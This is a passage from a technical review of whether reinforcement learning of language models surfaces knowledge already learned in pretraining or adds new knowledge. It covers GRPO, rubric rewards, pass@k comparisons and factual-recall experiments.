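# Whether reinforcement learning elicits pretrained knowledge or teaches new knowledge

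## The question and the terms it needs

Developers build a large language model in stages. In pretraining, they train the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The model acquires most of what it knows about subjects such as medicine or law at this stage. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives the model new knowledge or only brings out more reliably what it learned in pretraining.

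A medical case shows why the question is hard to settle from scores. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,034 medical questions that users had put to chatbots. For each question, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric listing what a good answer should contain, and a pool of 111 physicians corrected the drafts. Their work took 632 hours and cost about $15,000. The team then used the rubrics to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. Its score rose from 5.2% to 22.9% on the hard part of HealthBench, a test of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians.

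Several details suggest that the model learned to put medical knowledge it already had into its answers, rather than learning new medicine. Training runs typically stopped improving within about 20 updates, which is very little time to learn much medicine. The same model's score on a creative-writing test rose from 13.2 to 55.3, although it had trained only on medical questions. A model trained on GPT-5.1's uncorrected drafts reached 21.2% on the hard HealthBench questions, so the physicians' corrections account for less than two points there. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the training mainly improved helpfulness and safety, with little change in problem-solving depth. One of their results fits that conclusion a bit less well. On a separate test of medical reasoning, the drafts produced no gain, while the physicians' versions raised the model's score from 39.2 to 46.1.

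The answer determines how far training on expert rubrics can improve a model. If reinforcement learning only brings out what the model learned in pretraining, the physicians' own knowledge may not limit the model, because it supplies the answers and they only need to recognise good ones.

### Base model, policy and reward

The base model is the model just before the reinforcement learning under study. It may be purely pretrained or, like Qwen3-4B-Instruct, already instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, started from purely pretrained models for mathematics but mostly from instruction-tuned ones for code, where training purely pretrained models tends to be unstable. A comparison with an instruction-tuned base isolates the effect of the reinforcement learning but doesn't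 show what the earlier tuning added.

During training, the model is called the policy. A language model is a probability distribution over answers, so it may answer the same question correctly in only 3 of 128 attempts. Much of the dispute is about whether such a model "knows" the answer.

The reward is the score an answer receives. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check that gives 1 if the final number matches the known solution or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. A rubric reward comes from a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt. A second language model, the judge, decides whether the answer meets each criterion.

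### One step of training

Much of the work on this question uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One step goes as follows. The current policy writes several answers to the same prompt. This set is the group; Lyu and colleagues used 8 answers per prompt and *DeepSeekMath* 64. The checker or judge scores every answer. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean score from each individual score:

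advantage of an answer = its reward − mean reward of its group

Finally, the program adjusts the weights so that each word of an answer becomes more likely in its context if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The change is proportional to the size of the advantage.

Suppose 2 of 8 attempts at a problem are correct. The mean reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. The original version also divides these advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, giving +1.73 and −0.58. Some later versions skip this division, but that doesn't affect anything below.

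If all 8 attempts fail or all 8 succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the group produces no update. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) says such a group "teaches nothing". Practitioners treat these groups as waste. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards them and keeps sampling until the batch contains only prompts with mixed results.

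The mechanical reason to suspect that reinforcement learning cannot add much is that the policy never receives the correct answer. The checker has that answer but returns only a number for what the policy wrote. In distillation, a weaker model trains on answers written by a stronger one, so it can learn from text it would never have produced itself.

Even when a rare answer does turn up, GRPO reinforces it slowly, because it normally limits how far one update may shift a word's probability. *DAPO* points out that with the usual limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 0.01 gets no further push once it reaches 0.012, while a word at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 28% for this reason. A rare correct answer can still become common, but only if it keeps reappearing over many updates.

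### From a rubric to a number

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the standard formula. Each criterion has a weight, and the judge marks it 1 (met) or 0 (not met):

reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met ÷ sum of all weights

A verifiable reward is then the special case of a rubric with a single criterion, "the answer is correct".

In one of their examples, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A textbook formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, the usual unit for such doses), but the reference answer is an initial dose of only about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too fast is also dangerous. We can consider four of the rubric's seven criteria, with their printed weights, and four hypothetical attempts by a model, A to D.

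| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the dose formula correctly | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Points out of 16 | | 7 | 11 | 5 | 2 |
| Reward | | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
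| Advantage (mean reward 0.39) | | +0.05 | +0.30 | −0.08 | −0.27 |

Attempt B earns 5 + 4 + 2 = 11 of 16 points, a reward of 0.69, and the update favours it most. Rubrics are attractive in practice because they can produce an update even when no attempt is fully right, as happens here. A single right-or-wrong check on the dose would not have produced one.

Now look at the second row. The recommended dose is arguably the most expert item on the list, and it has no influence on the result. Every attempt scores 0 on it, so it separates none of them from the others. Delete the row and the total falls from 16 to 11 points, which stretches all four rewards by the same factor and leaves their order as it was. With the division by the standard deviation, the advantages come out exactly the same. Because the reward is a weighted sum, each criterion behaves like a small verifiable reward of its own,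 and one that every attempt meets, or none does, drops out. (The arithmetic is less clean when the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall mark, a variant that did best in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues.)

Researchers have tried to close the gap. In *RISE-RL*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) pick out heavily weighted criteria that a model's attempts keep missing and add them to the prompt for some extra attempts. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) give the model part of the rubric early in training and then withdraw it. Under both methods the model reads criteria written by experts, so the results are weak evidence about what training on scores alone can do.

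Rubrics can also contain penalties. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a rubric for an answer that introduces reinforcement learning, with +3 points for clear structure, +6 for explaining the key elements and −7 for confusing two of them. They divide by the positive points only, so an answer that does all three gets (3 + 6 − 7) ÷ 9 = 0.22. Dividing by the sum of all weights would give a flawless answer 9 ÷ 2 = 4.5, which makes no sense as a share of the available points. Gunjal and colleagues avoid this problem in training by wording the pitfalls positively, as in "avoids misinformation".

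### Eliciting and teaching

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, distinguish in general terms between training that elicits, which surfaces structure the model already contains but does not readily use, and training that teaches, which adds structure the model lacked. They explain that accuracy alone cannot tell these apart, because a latent ability and a missing one can look identical before training and both can improve with more data. They therefore measure, in bits, how much predictive structure the weights retain from the training examples. They developed this measure for training on labelled examples, whereas studies of reinforcement learning mostly rely on sampling.

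In sampling terms, training elicits an answer or behaviour if the base model already produced it at some measurable rate and training makes it likely. Training teaches a fact or skill if the base model could not produce it at any realistic sampling budget. The budget has to be realistic because, as Yue and colleagues note, even random words would eventually spell out a correct solution given an astronomical number of samples. They regard 128 or 1,024 samples as realistic. The distinction between eliciting and teaching therefore depends somewhat on the budget, and a claim that training "taught" something means little without the number of samples used to test it.

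The suspicion that reinforcement learning mostly elicits pretrained knowledge dates back to the paper that introduced GRPO, *DeepSeekMath*. *DeepSeekMath* reported that training made the majority answer among K samples correct more often, but did not raise pass@K, the share of problems for which at least one of K samples is correct. This is weak evidence at most, because the starting model was already instruction-tuned and the test covered only two sets of mathematics problems.

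### Four things "new knowledge" can mean

Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for different things. The clearest case of new knowledge is a fact absent from the weights, such as the dosing of a drug approved after the pretraining text was collected. Further training can add such facts to the weights. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that models could use new facts flexibly after training on varied restatements of them, together with questions and implications. Repeating one sentence worked much less well. That training presents the fact in writing, whereas reinforcement learning can reward it only after the model happens to guess it, and guesses complicate the definitions above. A model that knows nothing about a drug will still answer a yes-or-no question about it correctly half the time, and reward can then make it give the right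 answer consistently. By the sampling definition this counts as eliciting, although the information came from the checker. A good test therefore needs questions about facts that were not among the training questions.

Other facts are buried, meaning that they are in the weights but the model rarely produces them. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, measure this as accessibility, the number of times the correct answer appears in 128 samples before training. They call it a practical proxy, since a count of zero does not prove that a fact is missing. They test models on short factual answers without reasoning, and remove test questions that share a fact with the training set. This is the main test for both absent and buried facts. The models they call "base" are instruction-tuned.

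A skill can be new even when every part of it is familiar, because the combination can be new. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained tiny models from scratch on puzzle games in which a key usually opens a chest but a hammer is needed when the lock has changed. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine kinds of obstacle during reinforcement learning. Its probability of switching to that tool after repeated failures on that obstacle still rose by 93 percentage points, because the general rule, "after the default fails, try the other tool", had succeeded on other obstacles. So the claim that training reinforces only what the model already does holds for the skill but can fail for a single action. Comparisons of pass@k on mathematics and code provide evidence about skills, as do experiments that control everything a model has seen. Counts of how often a behaviour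 succeeds before training provide evidence about how rare a skill can be and still be learned.

The last sense is a habit of answering, such as covering more points, admitting uncertainty, or saying when to go to an emergency room. A rubric rewards such habits directly, and a model can pick them up without learning any new medical facts. Comparing a rubric-scored test with a multiple-choice exam helps to separate habits from knowledge. Using ordinary rubric training, without hints in the prompt, Zhou and colleagues raised the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B from 23.4 to 52.0 on a sample of HealthBench, while its score on the medical exam MedQA barely moved, from 61.8 to 62.3. The purely pretrained version gained even more on HealthBench, from 8.5 to 42.0, but lost seven points on MedQA. These gains seem to come almost entirely from habit. But when Hou and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3-14B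 on other rubrics, its MedQA score rose from 73.5 to 78.2. Either better recall of facts the model already knew or better reasoning about the questions could explain that rise. Telling them apart requires sampling the base model to see what it could already answer.

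## Testing what the base model could already solve

In the standard test, the base model and the trained model each attempt the same problems many times. If the base model solves a problem even once in 256 attempts, training only had to elicit the solution. Yue and colleagues ran the best-known version of this test, and much of the later dispute is about how to interpret their results.

Both models must get the same prompts and the same sampling settings. Yue and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, to 0.6. They allowed answers of up to 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words). They gave neither model any solved examples, although researchers often show base models a few. At each step, the models could choose only from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. Under this common setting, a solution that needs a token from the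 excluded 5% won't appear in any number of attempts. A finding that the base model "cannot" solve a problem therefore depends on the settings.

### Computing pass@k

One could measure pass@k by drawing exactly k answers to each problem and checking whether any is correct, but the result would depend a lot on luck. Researchers instead draw a larger number of answers, n, and count the correct ones, c. They then work out what share of all possible sets of k answers would contain at least one correct answer:

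pass@k for one problem = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. Suppose 2 of 10 answers are correct. There are 120 sets of three answers, and 56 of them contain no correct answer, so the estimated pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. This estimator is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages to the true value. The pass@k of a whole test is the average over its problems.

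If a model's true success rate on a problem is p, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a test has two problems, A and B, and the base model solves each 2% of the time. After training, the model solves A 90% of the time and never solves B.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 8 | 15% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

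On a single attempt, the trained model scores more than twenty times higher than the base model, but with 256 attempts it solves half as many problems. The two models' curves cross at k = 35 attempts. The example required no new knowledge, because the base model could already solve both problems.

The trained model may still contain what it needs to solve problem B, since the curve shows only that it no longer produces the solution. Because pass@k is an average, a model could start solving one problem and stop solving another without its score changing, so it helps to look at individual problems as well.

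### Where the curves cross

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues used the pretrained models Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used six tests, ranging from school arithmetic to the AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, to compare these models with versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning. For code, they used an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from a stronger one. They also tested a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with images.

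Across the tests, the trained model led at k = 1, but the base model overtook it as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, which consists of university-level problems in mathematics and science, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On the 2024 AIME, trained models led by nearly 30 points at k = 1 but were behind at the largest k.

Yue and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves to follow the change over time. They used GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and kept 821 similar problems for testing.

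| | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| Step 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| Step 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| Step 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the training problems, pass@1 rose from 26.1 to 42.5 between steps 150 and 450, while pass@256 fell from 66.3 to 64.3. On the test problems, nearly all of the improvement in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, during which pass@256 fell by less than one point. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by three points and pass@256 fell by more than four.

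Replacing GRPO with five other algorithms made little difference. On the test problems, the six trained models had a pass@1 between 23.8 and 28.1. The base model's pass@256 was 41 to 45 points higher, at 69.1. Yue and colleagues take this gap as a sign that current algorithms are far from using everything the base model can do. Coverage had hardly changed in these runs, whose GRPO figures match those at step 150. At k = 256, three of the six trained models scored above the base model, by at most 0.6 points.

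The lists of solved problems are largely consistent with the curves. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On part of a coding test, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, all but one of which the base model had also solved.

Yue and colleagues also asked whether the base model could already produce the trained model's reasoning, as well as its answers. They used perplexity, which is higher when a model finds a text less likely. The base and trained models each wrote 16 responses to two AIME problems. The trained model's responses had about the same perplexity under the base model as the more predictable of the base model's own, so the team concluded that the base model was already likely to write such responses.

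This is the weakest part of their case. Two problems are a very small sample, and perplexity is an average over all tokens, so a few decisive tokens can be very unlikely without raising it much. An answer of 1,000 tokens, each of which the base model would choose with a probability of 90%, has a perplexity of 1.11. If ten of those tokens instead have a probability of 1%, the perplexity rises only to 1.16, although the chance of the base model choosing all ten is one in 10^20.

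The paper's models were open and had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and larger models might behave differently. In their NeurIPS 2025 talk, Yue and colleagues added a preliminary check on Magistral-Medium, a larger model from Mistral, and reported the same conclusion. They also worded their summary more cautiously, saying that reinforcement learning as practised in the open-source community "may not yet" discover new strategies the way game-playing systems have.

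### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Some of the base model's successes at large k, where it gets many attempts at each problem, could be lucky guesses. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would produce the correct answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time.

To check whether the base model had reached its correct answers by luck, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind each model's correct answers to problems it solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, the base model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, after removing problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, they found sound solutions to 5 of 6 problems for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained one. These counts are small, but they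 don't suggest that the base model relied on luck more than the trained model did. Code provides a better check, because a program almost never passes all its unit tests by accident, and the curves crossed on coding problems too.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, think that lucky answers explain much more of the crossing. They proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, named after the "chain of thought" that a model writes before its answer. It uses the same estimator, but c counts only correct answers whose reasoning a judge model approves. The judge, an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, assessed each solution several times.

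Wen and colleagues compared the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B with its DAPO-trained version. Under plain pass@k, the base model caught up as before. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, up to k = 1,024. On two easier tests the difference was slight. On Minerva, where the base model had earlier led by a wide margin, the trained model showed no improvement under either measure. The researchers suggest this was because Minerva contains many physics problems and the model had trained only on mathematics with whole-number answers.

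They also offer a theoretical reason why rewarding correct answers should improve reasoning. Suppose that 10% of a model's attempts contain sound reasoning, which leads to the correct answer 80% of the time, while faulty reasoning does so 10% of the time. The mean reward is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. Before any division by the standard deviation, the average advantage is +0.63 for attempts with sound reasoning and −0.07 for the others. Training therefore favours sound reasoning even though only the answer is checked. This argument seems right, but it applies only if some attempts already contain sound reasoning. It explains how training makes good reasoning more frequent, which fits eliciting and teaching equally well.

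The empirical result depends on whether the judge can recognise bad reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested this by making controlled changes to 720 correct solutions. When they changed one number in the middle of the reasoning but kept the final answer, the judge that Wen and colleagues had used accepted 92% of the altered solutions, compared with 90% of the originals. When they made only the final answer wrong, the judge still accepted 71%.

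Two larger judges accepted fewer wrong answers (18% and 34%), but they also missed the altered numbers. Their acceptance rates rose to 25% and 54% when the same wrong number appeared throughout the solution. If they had been checking the mathematics, those rates should have fallen or stayed the same, so they seem mostly to check whether the reasoning agrees with the answer.

The stricter measure lowers scores only slightly on newer models. Taşaltı and colleagues found that pass@64 exceeded its judged version by an average of 19.7 points for models of the Qwen2.5 generation, but by 4.1 points for more recent ones.

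Wen and colleagues could still be right. The judges rejected a large share of the older models' correct answers, and four different judges produced similar averages, so their verdicts presumably reflect something real in those solutions. But the judges probably weren't checking the steps carefully, and CoT-Pass@K can't support the claim that the base model's successes were mostly luck.

### How certain the losses are

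The pass@k curves of the base and trained models may only appear to cross. Each curve comes from a limited number of problems, and the values at neighbouring k reuse the same answers, so a chance dip at large k can look like a steady trend. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) presents a test that accepts a crossing only if the trained model is reliably ahead at some small k and reliably behind at some larger one.

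Yang applied the test to nine publicly available trained models at the answer lengths researchers usually allow. Only one passed, and narrowly. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine. For all four, the curves crossed visibly, between k = 25 and k = 74, but three of the crossings could have been chance. Yang's work only partly repeats the original study, because half of the test problems came from MATH-500, which that study also used, and the other half came from another model's training set.

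A crossing may be real even if it fails this test. For one of the nine models, Yang calculated that a test with 1,000 problems would detect a loss of the estimated size only 21% of the time. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models had measured losses of about 2 points, as large as losses that the same method confirmed elsewhere.

The limit on answer length strongly affected the comparison. Base models often write longer answers, and the checker counts an unfinished answer as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space on 31% of its attempts and its trained version on 12%, and the curves did not cross. At 16,000 tokens they crossed visibly but not reliably. At 32,000 tokens, with far fewer answers cut off, the crossing was reliable. Tight limits can therefore make a trained model's coverage look better than it is. They can also make it look worse. On coding problems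 with a limit of 2,000 tokens, two trained models fell below their base at every k up to 64.

For the cleanest comparison, Yang used 1,060 competition problems, removed those that overlapped with one model's training set, and allowed 32,000 tokens. The base models had already been distilled from a stronger model, so the comparison measures only the effect of the later reinforcement learning.

| Trained model | Lead over base at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Reliable crossing |
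|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | no |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | no |

Coverage shrinks in some models, but by much less than the 9 points on Minerva might suggest, and it need not shrink at all. Consistent with this, *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that the curves must cross if the losses extend into a long tail of problems that the base model very rarely solves, but need not otherwise. This would also explain why some longer training runs widened coverage.

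Yang also looked at which problems the models could no longer solve after training. Two problems from the 2024 AIME behaved almost exactly like A and B in the example above. The base model solved each of them in 14 of 128 attempts, while the trained model solved one in 105 and the other in none. Across the test, the average hard problem became easier, and the whole drop at large k came from the 2–3% of previously solvable problems whose solve rate fell to zero.

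On these lost problems, the trained model almost always finishes its answer but repeatedly gives the same wrong one, often the base model's most common mistake. It failed on most of them even when Yang gave it up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes such losses to the rarity of correct attempts. If the model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, about 85% of groups of 8 attempts contain no correct one. Training can therefore shift the model towards a wrong approach before any correct attempt is rewarded. Because GRPO skips groups without a success, the shift must come from training on other problems, which changes the same weights.

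### Narrowing as overtraining

Falling coverage does not show that a model learned nothing new, because the model may have learned to solve some problems while losing the ability to solve a larger number of others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that this happens when training continues for too long on problems the model can already solve.

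Their argument starts from the formula for pass@k. If 1 of 8 attempts at a problem succeeds during training, and 1/8 is the true success rate, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − (7/8)^256, which differs from 1 by about one part in 10^15. Further training on this problem can raise pass@1 but cannot meaningfully raise pass@256. It can also make the model's answers less varied, which lowers the chance of solving other problems. By this standard, most updates in an ordinary run cannot expand the set of problems the model can solve.

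Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over a set of about 7,500 problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on Minerva and a set of olympiad problems rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. In the run by Yue and colleagues, most of the benefit also came early and most of the loss late.

The base model failed to solve 265 of 976 test problems in 256 attempts each. After two passes through the training set, the trained model solved 70 of those 265 at least once. After twenty passes, it solved 38 of them, but it failed to solve 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved.

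Most of the 70 new problems are very weak evidence of a gain, because 43 of them were solved only once in 256 attempts after training. If a model's success rate has not changed and it succeeds only once across two batches of 256 attempts, that success is equally likely to fall in either batch. Only 3 of the 70 problems had five or more successes. With an unchanged success rate, a total of five successes would all fall in the second batch about 3% of the time, so a few such cases could occur by chance in a test of this size. The evidence for losses is firmer, since 32 of the 152 lost problems had at least five successes before training.

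A second experiment gives better support. Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all 8 attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on their two harder tests. Ordinary GRPO makes no update when every attempt fails, so their version gives each wrong answer a negative score. This makes the wrong answers less likely and leaves more probability for all other answers, including correct ones that have not come up yet.

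This does widen coverage, but it is hard to call it teaching. The model was never shown a correct solution or rewarded for one. The checker's only feedback was that certain answers were wrong, so the solutions the model later found must have come from abilities it already had. A refined version of the method, which also trained on problems with a few successes, roughly matched the base model's pass@256 on three of four tests. On the fourth, the 2025 AIME, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. The experiments cover one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters.

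### A few decisions account for most of the gain

Another approach is to examine the answers to see which changes produce the improvement. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base, a purely pretrained model, with a version they had trained with GRPO. On 120 AIME problems, training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

One experiment had the base model write the answers, but inserted the trained model's most likely next token whenever it differed from the base model's. These insertions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1.

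Part of the effect came from the first word, which for the trained model was usually "Alright". When Zhang and colleagues made the base model start with that word and write the rest itself, pass@1 rose to 13.2%, which was 35% of the gain. "Alright" contains no mathematics, so this part of the gain must have come from abilities the base model already had.

The later choices are harder to interpret. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed places, to imitate how the trained model checks itself, cut pass@1 to 4.5%. Making the base model favour its most likely answers more strongly did not help on the AIME either. So the trained model has learned something about which choice to make at which point, and a general preference for likely answers does not replace it. Most of the replacements that Zhang and colleagues examined were ordinary changes of wording, which makes it difficult to say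 what the model has learned.

The combined model also did well with many attempts. Its pass@256 was 67.5%, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. The lead over the trained model is statistically reliable, but the lead over the base model could be due to chance. The trained model's decisions are thus more useful than its own narrow coverage suggests. Zhang and colleagues say that this does not establish new reasoning paths. The base model wrote 96% of the tokens, and it solved about as many problems as the trained model when each had 256 attempts.

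These results also show the limits of the perplexity test. Perplexity is averaged over thousands of tokens, so a few unusual choices barely affect it, even though they can change the rest of the answer. With the borrowed tokens, the base model's answers grew from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200, nearly as long as the trained model's.

### What zero successes prove

A claim that training taught a model to solve a problem depends on evidence that the base model couldn't already solve it. But a base model that fails k attempts may still have a small chance of success. If its true success rate is p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/k. So after k failures, we can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below roughly 3/k.

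If a model fails all 128 attempts at a problem, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 2.3%. The limit falls to 1.2% for 256 failed attempts and 0.3% for 1,024. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 28% chance of failing all 128 attempts. In a test with 100 such problems, the base model would appear unable to solve about 28, although it can solve all of them.

The model attempts each problem many times during training, so it can find solutions that didn't appear when the base model was tested. In the runs by Chen and colleagues, the model made 8 attempts at each training problem in each of 20 passes, or 160 in total. Even if its success rate stayed at 1%, it would have an 80% chance of solving the problem at least once, and training could then reinforce that solution. To show that a solution was out of reach, a researcher should give the base model many more attempts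 at the problem than the model made during training. Even that may not be enough, because practice on similar problems can raise the success rate during training.

The same arithmetic applies to a single criterion in a rubric. In the sodium bicarbonate example, all four attempts missed the recommended dose of about 150 mEq. A model that gives the right dose half the time would still miss it four times in a row in 6% of cases. Failing a criterion on every attempt in a small group is therefore weak evidence of what the model knows. A better test would be to sample a few hundred answers from the base model and grade them on that criterion alone.

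## Testing whether facts are added or only recalled

Facts allow a cleaner test than mathematics or code of whether reinforcement learning adds knowledge or only elicits it, as long as the answers are hard to guess and the training doesn't give them away. A model can sometimes solve a new mathematics problem by combining steps it already knows, but it can't work out who directed an obscure film that way, so it has to guess unless its weights contain the answer.

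No test rules out guessing completely. A dam named after Manuel M. Torres is unlikely to be in Norway, and a model with no other information about the dam can use the name as a clue. Researchers make correct guesses less likely by asking for names, dates and places with many possible values.

### Facts that a model holds but cannot recall

A model may answer a question wrongly because it lacks the fact or because it fails to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these cases using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They show the model the article up to the point where the answer appears, then have it either continue the text or answer a question about the missing item. They count the model as knowing the fact if more than half of its responses to either task are correct.

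The recall test withholds the article and uses four questions about each fact, two in each direction. For example, one fact is that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may name the club when asked about Oasis, yet fail to name the band when asked about the club. To count as knowing the fact, it must answer all four questions correctly more than half the time.

By these standards, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 held 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points in how often the models held them, but often by more than 25 points in how often the models recalled them.

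Judging by these figures, reinforcement learning could improve factual answers a great deal without adding any facts. The gain may be smaller than they indicate, because the article can contain hints and the recall standard is strict. Developers also almost certainly train on Wikipedia, so the models probably hold a smaller share of specialist knowledge than of the facts in Wikipedia.

Models can overcome many of these recall failures without new information. When they could reason before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they held but could not recall directly.

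### Keeping the test facts out of training

Reinforcement learning can turn a lucky guess on a training question into a lasting answer, even when many answers are possible. If a model guesses evenly among 50 possible years for an event and training gives it 40 attempts, it has a 55% chance of guessing the right year at least once.

Yang and colleagues' training gave each question 40 attempts (5 in each of 8 passes), so they removed test questions that covered the same fact as a training question. They found the ten training questions most similar to each test question, then used a judge model to check whether any covered the same fact. This removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches.

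The filter still allowed some overlap. Two questions about the same person counted as different facts if they asked for different things. Two questions with the same answer also counted as different facts. Rewarding the model for answering one question with a famous name could therefore help it on another, even if it recalled nothing new.

The team trained instruction-tuned models from three families and told them to answer with a single name or term, without reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored each answer 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training.

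| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 → 69.9 | 30.2 → 46.4 | 23.5 → 31.4 | 5.4 → 4.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 54.9 → 65.9 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 3.6 → 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.4 → 59.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 | 17.0 → 22.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

On Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-72B scored 34.6 before this training and 49.6 after it. Training brought Qwen2.5-7B, a model about a tenth the size, roughly level with the larger model's earlier score. Models trained on one question set also improved on the others, except SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult questions, so they had learned more than the conventions of a single test.

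Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the correct answer to each training question, worked much less well than reinforcement learning on Natural Questions, raising Qwen2.5-7B only to 23.7. The model memorised the training answers without getting much better at other questions. On PopQA, whose questions cover a small number of relations such as a film's director, fine-tuning reached 22.1 and almost matched reinforcement learning.

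Sampling more answers from the model without reinforcement learning didn't reproduce the gain either. Scores barely rose when the researchers drew 32 answers to each question and took the most common one. A majority vote helps only if the model already gives the correct answer most often, and for these questions it usually didn't.

Part of the measured gain may come from wording. Yang and colleagues had human annotators check 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The judge never accepted an answer that the annotators rejected, which is good evidence that the models hadn't learned to get wrong answers past it. But it wrongly rejected 11 of the 56 correct answers from before training and only 5 of the 64 from after. The number of correct answers therefore rose by 14 according to the judge and by 8 according to the annotators. These samples are too small to measure the gain itself,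 but they suggest that training also taught the models to phrase correct answers in a way the judge accepts.

### Which facts came within reach

To find out where the gains came from, the team sampled 128 answers to each test question before training and counted the correct ones. This count is the question's accessibility. They also measured the repair rate, which is the share of questions the model answered correctly after training among those it had got wrong before training when it always chose its most likely next word.

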